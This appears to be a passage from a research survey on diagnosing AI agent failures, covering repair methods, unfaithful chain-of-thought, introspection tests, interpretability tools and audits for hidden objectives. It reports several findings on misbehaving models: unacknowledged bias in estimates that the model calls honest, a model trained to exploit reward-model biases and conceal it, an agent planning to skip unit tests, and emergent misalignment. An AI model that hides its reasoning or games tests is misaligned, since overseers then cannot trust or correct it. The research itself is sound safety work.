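Luan and colleagues did include plain retries. They collected 536 failures on web tasks by three multi-agent systems that all ran on the same DeepSeek model. Their method looks for visible symptoms, such as repeating the same action or ignoring a condition of the task. When it finds one, it restores the run to that point and adds an instruction that addresses the symptom.

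| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Retry from the start | 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Reflect on the failed answer, then retry | 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Get advice from a critic agent, then retry | 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Edit at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Edit at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Edit at a step with symptoms | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

The symptom-guided edits repaired almost three times as many failures as plain retries, with one attempt instead of three, but left about four in five failures unrepaired. This is some of the best evidence that a diagnosis can help more than retrying alone. The two methods did not use exactly the same amount of computation, since the guided edits required an LLM to check each step for symptoms. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the tailored instruction.

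Reflection and criticism did no better than retrying, so feedback that sounds like a diagnosis may add nothing. An agent may also succeed without correcting its original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages the agents read didn't contain the data. On a plain retry, an agent gave the accepted answer of 30% but said that it had relied on general historical patterns.

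### Repairing the system behind the run

Editing a transcript repairs only that run. To help later customers, the shop has to make a lasting change, for example to the tool's documentation, the scaffold or the agent's instructions.

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested diagnosis-based repairs with a system called FlowFixer. It works on agent workflows, which people build by connecting ready-made components called nodes. An LLM writes rules for what each node should do, for example that a travel plan must stay within the user's budget. FlowFixer checks the failed run against these rules, picks the node most likely to be responsible and classifies the cause as one of 16 types. It then edits the workflow and reruns it on the original input. If the new run also fails, FlowFixer can try another repair or return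 to the diagnosis.

In tests on 443 failures, FlowFixer repaired 71.3%, compared with 43.7% to 59.4% for six other repair methods. The published scores also make it possible to calculate how often each method named both the right node and the right cause:

| Method | Right node and cause | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 25% | 44% |
| RepairAgent | 40% | 51% |
| GEPA | 48% | 59% |
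| SelfHeal | 48% | 55% |
| ReCreate | 49% | 59% |
| Scope | 52% | 53% |
| FlowFixer | 74% | 71% |

Better diagnosis generally went with more repairs, but some failures were repaired without a fully correct diagnosis. SWE-agent repaired 43.7% of the failures and fully diagnosed only about 25.5%, so it must have repaired at least 18% of all failures without a fully correct diagnosis, possibly because different causes can have the same remedy. FlowFixer's guide recommends stricter prompts for poor prompt design, for faulty planning and for answers that depart from the task, so mistaking one of these causes for another might not prevent a repair.

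The experiment that comes closest to testing how worse diagnosis affects repair removed the list of causes from FlowFixer. The system still found the right node in 80.2% of cases, down from 84.4%, but its accuracy in naming the cause once it had the right node fell from 87.9% to 54.4%. The repair rate fell from 71.3% to 53.5%. This supports the view that knowing where a failure happened is not enough to repair it, but it isn't a clean test because FlowFixer also uses the type of cause to choose a repair strategy.

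The experiments didn't include a deliberately wrong diagnosis or a retry of the unchanged workflow. The missing retry matters because FlowFixer's list of causes includes network fluctuations and unavailable services, which can disappear on a second attempt. FlowFixer used about 17,000 tokens per repair and the other methods used 14,000 to 38,000, so the amount of computation alone is unlikely to explain its lead over them.

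*BenchTrace* (2026) offers further evidence that identifying the cause of a failure matters as well as locating it. Agents that correctly detected, located and explained a failure were significantly more likely to avoid it in a later test. Locating the failure correctly was, by itself, associated with doing worse. These are correlations, and some failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid.

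A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose which permanent part of a customer-service agent to replace, such as a support manual or an instruction. It learned from replays that compared task success with and without each change. Of 83 failed telephone-support tasks, it named the right part in 67 and recovered 52, so at least 15 tasks still failed despite a correct diagnosis. It also broke one of the 31 tasks the agent had originally completed.

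The training replays may help explain why a single repair can achieve less than expected. Replacing a part changed the outcome in 11% of tests when it was the only part replaced, and in 31% when other parts had already been replaced. This fits Cook's view that failures come from combinations of faults, and it means that testing one change at a time can miss a part that matters.

### Experiments with people

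In most companies, a developer decides what to change, and it isn't obvious that more information will help them. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prediction were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A price model is much simpler than an agent, so this finding is mainly a reason to test debugging tools on people before assuming the tools work.

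*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a two-part test of AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again. In the first part, six participants each looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked the visual overview and the ability to go back. In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer.

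The study looked mainly at how developers work with such a tool. It had no group that simply reran the agents, and six or eight people are too few to measure a modest difference in repair rates. Everyone in the second part started with the diagnosis, so the results can't show how much it helped.

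## Experiments on whether an agent's own explanation is true

A developer who has no diagnosis can ask the agent for one. The shop would then have two explanations from its refund agent. The first is in the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. There, at step 3, the agent wrote "the customer is due €4,800". The second is the answer the agent writes eleven days later, when the shop asks it why it paid so much. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour. Either explanation can be fluent and plausible without being faithful.

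The chain of thought came before the payment and stayed in the context, so the model could read "€4,800" there when it chose the amount. That text may therefore be part of the cause, but the later answer can't be, because the model wrote it after the payment. To get that answer, the scaffold sends the model the transcript with a question at the end, and the model writes a likely continuation, as it does with any other text. A different model could write an equally convincing answer from the same transcript.

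If the same model rereads exactly the same text, it largely repeats the internal computations of step 3, so its answer could in principle draw on them, but nothing guarantees that it does. The answer is less likely to draw on them if the scaffold has since condensed the context or the provider has updated the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations can vary between identical runs, so the shop should ask more than once.

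### Planting a hint

Nobody knows the true cause of most model outputs, so experimenters introduce a known one. They add a hint to the input, check whether it changes the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose the shop runs a test copy of the refund agent 100 times, and it pays the wrong amount in 20 runs. The shop then adds a sentence to the customer's message stating that order amounts are in euros, and the agent pays the wrong amount in 80 of 100 runs. Some of those 80 would have gone wrong anyway. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, estimate the share of runs that an influence changed as follows:

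affected share = (rate with hint − rate without hint) ÷ (1 − rate without hint)

Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 75 of the 100 runs. If the reasoning cites the customer's sentence in 15 of the wrong payments, it omits the sentence in at least 60 of the 75 affected runs, and the disclosure rate is at most 20%. The estimate applies only to the group, so the shop still can't tell whether the sentence or chance caused the wrong payment in any single run.

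*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a biased prompt influenced models' answers, the models justified those answers without acknowledging the bias. Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning raised disclosure at first but soon stopped helping.

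Such averages may understate how useful a model's explanations are for diagnosis. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone investigating a failure is mostly looking for harmful influences. But the study tested only one model, on puzzles, and a model can acknowledge a hint without having followed it.

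### Influences from values and tool results

Betley and colleagues note that recent models often ignore planted hints, which leaves fewer cases to count. They therefore tested whether a model's preferences affect its answers. In one task, the user asks for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that depends on the estimate. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the user and a friend will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other prompts reverse the rule. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that favors the good cause about half the time.

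Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that triggered the good donation about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one run, the estimate had to be below 40 million to trigger the good donation. Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning. Gemini and Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. In the Claude models, much of the bias came from runs in which they denied it in their reasoning. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed most of the tasks on Claude.

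Another of their tests is closer to an agent's ordinary work. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.4, received a file with four answers to each of ten questions and had to pick the best answers. A single model had written all the answers, but they were randomly labelled with the names of four different models. Both agents preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models. On a set of maths proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and "gpt-4o" 26% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would choose each 25% of the time.

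Each agent did 250 runs on each of two sets of questions, and the text for the user never mentioned the labels as a reason. Betley and colleagues didn't check the agents' reasoning or tool calls in this test, so the result covers only what a user would read. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the preference in both, while a vaguer request for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. The researchers found both the cause and the fix by changing the labels and instructions, without relying on the agents' explanations.

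Much of what an agent reads arrives through tools, and this seems to affect whether its chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The models also received identically worded information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The chain of thought counted as disclosing the influence only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

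All 15 models disclosed the influence less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also less frequent when the model had to infer the leaning from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary. A system prompt asking models to name their sources narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in only seven models, in some cases because they disclosed less often for user messages.

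The exact percentages are uncertain, because an LLM judged whether each text disclosed the influence, and a second LLM judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model. But both judges found the same pattern. The experimenters also wrote the tool call, so the models only had to continue after it. Still, hint tests that use only the user's message probably overstate how much an agent's reasoning reveals. In the refund run, the misleading "4800" came from a tool.

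### Asking the agent afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted hints into models' reasoning and found that they changed the models' answers. They then asked the models to explain the change. Across 30,000 follow-up questions, the models failed to mention the influence of extreme hints more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead.

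*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) describes over 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned hints on their own but reported noticing them when asked directly. These reports are of limited use to an investigator. The hint is still in the context, so any model that reads the transcript can confirm that it is there, and a model can notice a hint without being swayed by it.

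The question can also reveal the answer. If the shop asks "Why did you pay €4,800 for a €48 lamp?", the agent can work out from the question alone that it confused cents with euros. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged the ages of writers and explained their reasoning after learning the truth. One model used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other. Its judgements also depended most on the bias it described.

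Explanations can still carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models made yes-or-no judgements, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

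gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could also supply. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.

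Questions about an agent's general tendencies seem to work worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did, with scores of 0.35 and 0.24. Larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. The shop should therefore ask the agent about the payout rather than about how it usually handles money.

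An agent's explanation of its own behavior is safest to use as a hypothesis to test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations this way, although a separate investigating agent proposed them. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator suspected that the parameter names were misleading the model. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. An investigation cost about $1 to $2.

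Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict, from their own transcripts, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of cases that the training hadn't covered. Training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended answers had mixed results. An answer from the refund agent is similarly useful if it suggests an experiment. If the agent says "The order result gave no unit", then adding "cents" should prevent the mistake, and the shop can test this by running the agent 30 times with the word and 30 times without it.

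### Why the reasoning text is still worth reading

A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation without writing anything down, so on long tasks it often has to put intermediate results into text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments in which models struggled to evade monitoring on tasks that required written reasoning. It also reviews tests in which most current frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor.

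Monitoring requires only that a reader can detect the influence or behaviour in question, even if some of the reasoning is false. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness and monitorability separately. In its reasoning during the giraffe run, the model denied any bias, but it kept returning to the threshold as it lowered its estimate, which could have made a careful reader suspicious. Claude models were nevertheless among the hardest to monitor on that task.

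Reading agents' reasoning text has exposed real faults. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping unit tests. Training that rewards or penalizes what an agent writes in its reasoning, for example by penalizing reasoning about cheating, can make the text less informative.

Gross mismatches between reasoning and answer may also be rare in strong models when nobody plants a hint. According to MATS, a research programme, Arcuschin and colleagues found justifications made up after the fact in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. These models are old, and the researchers could catch only the kinds of rationalisation they looked for.

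For diagnosis, an agent's reasoning is better evidence of what happened than of why. A model may even decide before it reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict a tool call from a model's activations before the model had written a word. A visible mistake in the reasoning may also be harmless. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often reached correct answers to school maths problems through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

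The shop can make the record more trustworthy by changing how the agent works. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measured the gap between the intermediate results that models stated and those that their answers depended on. Across eight models and four datasets, moving the intermediate result into a tool call almost closed this gap. The refund agent could pass the order amount and its unit to a small program that calculates the payout. The model might still enter the wrong unit, but the log would record which unit determined the payment.

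### Reports about internal states

The experiments described so far compare explanations with behaviour. Researchers have also tested whether models can report directly on what is happening inside them, which would give more reason to trust the explanations an agent gives after it acts.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed a known concept inside a model and asked whether the model noticed. For the concept of text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on such text and subtracted its activations on a control prompt, which left a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that such an injection was possible and added the pattern to its activations during the conversation. In control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without adding anything.

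Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, at the strength and place in the model that worked best. They reported it before their output could have revealed it, so they weren't reading back what they had written. The models may have made up other details in their reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows why control trials matter. It repeated the experiment on versions of the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, including the base model, which predicts text but has not had the further training that makes it an assistant:

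| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports a concept after an injection | Reports a concept without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported a concept in 40% of trials where one was present, but it did so just as often when there was none (last column). The assistant rarely reported a concept, but its reports were genuine detections. Removing the tendency to refuse raised detection sharply, so training may teach models to deny internal states that they can detect. Even then, the model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

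*Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise found internal signs of detection in open models whose text denied any injection. It also discusses the possibility that models may notice only that something is unusual, without knowing that it comes from inside. Other experiments support this interpretation, since models in them couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input.

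In an experiment closer to the shop's question, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of a past action therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript. But its second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

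These results are far from showing that a model can reliably explain the refund. The experimenters injected strong, artificial signals and asked the model whether it detected anything, while the shop wants to know why the model misread an ordinary number. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a more direct test that checks whether a decision and the later report about it share the same internal computation. This test requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that run agents don't have.

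### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Outside investigators often don't have the full reasoning text either. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return the raw text through their developer interfaces, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). OpenAI returns only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Anthropic's practice has varied. *When the Chain Breaks* lists raw text for Claude Opus 4, but Betley and colleagues worked mainly from summaries for newer Claude models. *Beyond Training* also describes an Anthropic setting that omits the text and returns only a signature. An agent can use an encrypted block, like the one Codex receives, to continue its work, but an outside investigator can't read the reasoning in it.

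The model that writes a summary of an agent's reasoning can introduce errors. Betley and colleagues obtained raw reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8 and found it three to four times as long as the summaries. On the estimation tasks with a bet, the model seemed to admit in some summaries that the threshold had influenced its estimate, but it never did so in the raw texts. For example, a summary might contain "still below the 31M threshold, so I need to reconsider my assumptions", where the raw text probably mentioned the threshold and the revision without connecting them. This explanation is tentative because Betley and colleagues didn't have both versions of the same runs. Summaries also sometimes left out claims of honesty that were in the raw text.

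For the refund agent, suppose the raw reasoning reads "Amount 4800, currency EUR. The customer is due €4,800." A summary could turn this into "No unit was given, so I assumed euros," which gives a cause that the model never wrote down. The shop would then probably rewrite the tool's documentation, which wouldn't help if the scaffold had cut off the unit.

Hidden reasoning also limits experiments. With the raw reasoning text from an open-weight model, the shop could delete the sentence about €4,800, let the agent continue and see whether the payout changed. The shop can't edit a sentence inside an encrypted block, but it can still change the order result, the instructions or the case note and run the agent again, because it controls those parts of the context.

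Outsiders who study incidents usually see even less. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out the chain of thought because it may be sensitive.

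## Evidence from inside the model

Suppose the shop's record shows that the line "amounts are in cents" was in the refund agent's context at step 3. The documentation included the line and the scaffold supplied it, but the model still wrote €4,800. The transcript can't show whether the model didn't use the line or used it but gave more weight to something else. Interpretability researchers look for the answer in the model's activations. The shop would need an open-weight model or the developer's help to do this.

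### Attribution graphs

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore train a second system to re-express activations as "features", patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how much one feature raised or lowered another on the way to the output. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

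The graph for the sum 36 + 59 contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

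A graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. The researchers test this hypothesis by changing features in the real model. In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the Dallas features activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

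Another graph showed the steps behind a case of unfaithful reasoning. The problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku couldn't compute, and the user suggested a final answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would produce it, and when the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning changed to match. The graph didn't show why the model relied on the suggestion, because the method takes as given which earlier text the model attends to. This is a serious gap for the refund error, because if the model passed over the line about cents, the shop would want to know why.

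Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are selected successes, mostly on short prompts. An experienced user could usually understand a good graph in one or two hours, not counting any testing. The researchers also warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding no problem is weak evidence that the model is safe.

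### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method produces text that people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as follows:

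share recovered = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared distance of activations from their average)

A second copy that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether the description is readable or true, so the researchers first train the pair on ordinary summaries written by another model.

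They used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91", computed while the model read the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The transcript alone would show that the model contradicted its tool, but not that it already had an answer when it made the call.

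The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. False claims like this were common and didn't become rarer with training. Readers can catch them by checking the transcript, but they can't use it to check claims about what the model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by other means.

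They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In another check, they edited a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written poem changed the rhyme about half the time.

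A second edit is more convincing because it didn't name the desired output. The instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, the model gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change to its activations. However, the original behaviour was fragile and doesn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

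Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing a 200,000-token transcript in full would take 100 million tokens. The researchers consider the method impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. For a long agent run, someone has to find the suspicious steps in the record before applying the method to them.

### A blind search for a planted flaw

In these cases the investigators already knew which behaviour to explain. Marks and colleagues tested a harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it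 was doing so.

Four teams then searched for the flaw without knowing what it was, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights (its trained numbers) and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data.

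Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the search with an AI agent as the investigator and varied its tools. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data, but an agent that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations found the root cause without that data. It typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into features, didn't reliably help. Their features revealed the preference for chocolate but not the reason for it.

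These results may somewhat overstate how well the new method works, because the researchers had adjusted their automatic grader to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The results also depend on which layer is examined. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. Agents with only the early training text, which included the fake study, did better than agents with all the training data, because the agents with all the data mostly searched the wrong part of it.

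So investigators needed more than conversation to find this cause reliably. Either the training data or the activations could lead them from the chocolate to the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the same flaw with attribution graphs. A feature for the fake study's biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. The model had also picked up habits from the study that it hadn't been directly trained to show, such as adding a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to 12%. The chocolate habit also came from a direct association with recipes that didn't pass through those features, so a repair aimed only at the hidden goal could leave part of the habit in place.

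### Comparison with simpler tools

Sheshadri and colleagues compared internal tools with ordinary prompting on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to resist admitting it. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses about each model. When the agent could only talk to the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

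The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts, such as the opening words of a document for the tested model to continue. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Internal tools helped with some models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group that was easiest to audit. On models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered the average by about four points. One internal tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

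Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might do better. The benchmark also tests how well an investigator finds an unknown flaw, whereas the refund shop already knows what went wrong. Still, these results are a good reason to try varied prompts on a model before examining its internals.

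### Persona features and retraining

An OpenAI study connects internal evidence to a correction. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave broadly, which they call "emergent misalignment". GPT-4o, after further training on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside:

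1. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after the bad training, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen.
2. They added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations and kept those that most increased misbehaviour.
3. They subtracted the strongest of these from the badly trained models, to see whether the misbehaviour fell.
4. They read the texts that activated each remaining feature most, to work out what it represented.

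The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the normal model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models. These interventions are much stronger evidence that the feature causes misbehaviour than a correlation would be.

The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the standard test still showed no misbehaviour. In these experiments, misbehaviour became visible only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice and 75% for code.

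To repair a model trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misbehaviour fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Both repairs were ordinary training on good examples and didn't use the persona feature. Anyone who knew that bad code had caused the misbehaviour could have tried them, so the study doesn't show that the repair depended on the internal finding. Knowing the cause did matter somewhat, because by the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

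Later experiments used the internal finding in the correction itself, with mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misbehaviour rate of 1.6% when a persona pattern was removed from the activations throughout a light form of further training, compared with 4.75% without the intervention and 4.4% when a random pattern was removed. In another experiment, however, pushing the model away from the persona during full training raised misbehaviour from about 24% to 51%. Training may have compensated for the push, but whatever the reason, engineers can correctly identify a feature without knowing how to intervene on it.

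### Steering an agent's decisions

In the persona experiments, models mostly answered single questions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent on live websites. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and received a list of the possible actions on each page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a car, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

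A linear probe, a type of formula that can also pick out faulty steps in a transcript, detected invalid actions before the agent had written anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, it would rate the invalid one as riskier about 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along a similar probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At these rates, the number of invalid actions per 1,000 would fall from 326 to about 96, including 47 that were valid before the change.

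Aghzal and colleagues regard this as only a partial explanation. Changing the layout of the action list greatly weakened the correction, so the probe had partly learned the format. Adjusting the parts of the model that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of the errors. The model often seemed to have settled on a plan, such as searching, that didn't fit the site, but the researchers couldn't identify what in the list had led to that plan. A simpler safeguard would be a few lines of code in the scaffold to check whether each action is on the list. This could catch every invalid action, since an action counted as invalid if it wasn't on the list, but it wouldn't determine what the agent should do instead.

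Total scores can hide the harm that such corrections do. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) altered activations at the point where a model decides whether to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. In Phi-3.5-mini, the change produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched, so it must have corrected 107 wrong ones. Random changes of the same size produced a net gain of only 14, which suggests the researchers had found something real about the error.

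Li and Li also checked whether the altered decisions were correct, since an agent that stops making a wrong tool call may wrongly decline instead. On Qwen3-8B, 73% of the errors that changed became correct decisions. A simpler method, which adjusted the model's output scores, achieved almost the same net gain, but only 64% of the errors it changed became correct.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

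A complete account of a model's computation would not explain why the model learned to compute that way, but in one case reading activations helped researchers find out. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

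Training-data attribution tries to do this systematically. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the aim as scoring each training example by how much giving it more or less weight would change a chosen behaviour. In the simplest version:

influence of an example = behaviour after training on all the data − behaviour after training without that example

Measuring directly how removing a training example would change a model's predictions requires a new training run for every example. Methods based on the Shapley value also need repeated retraining, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls infeasible even for moderately sized models. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the effect mathematically from the finished model.

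Estimates of how training examples influence a model are often unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing the examples or changing their weight. Methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

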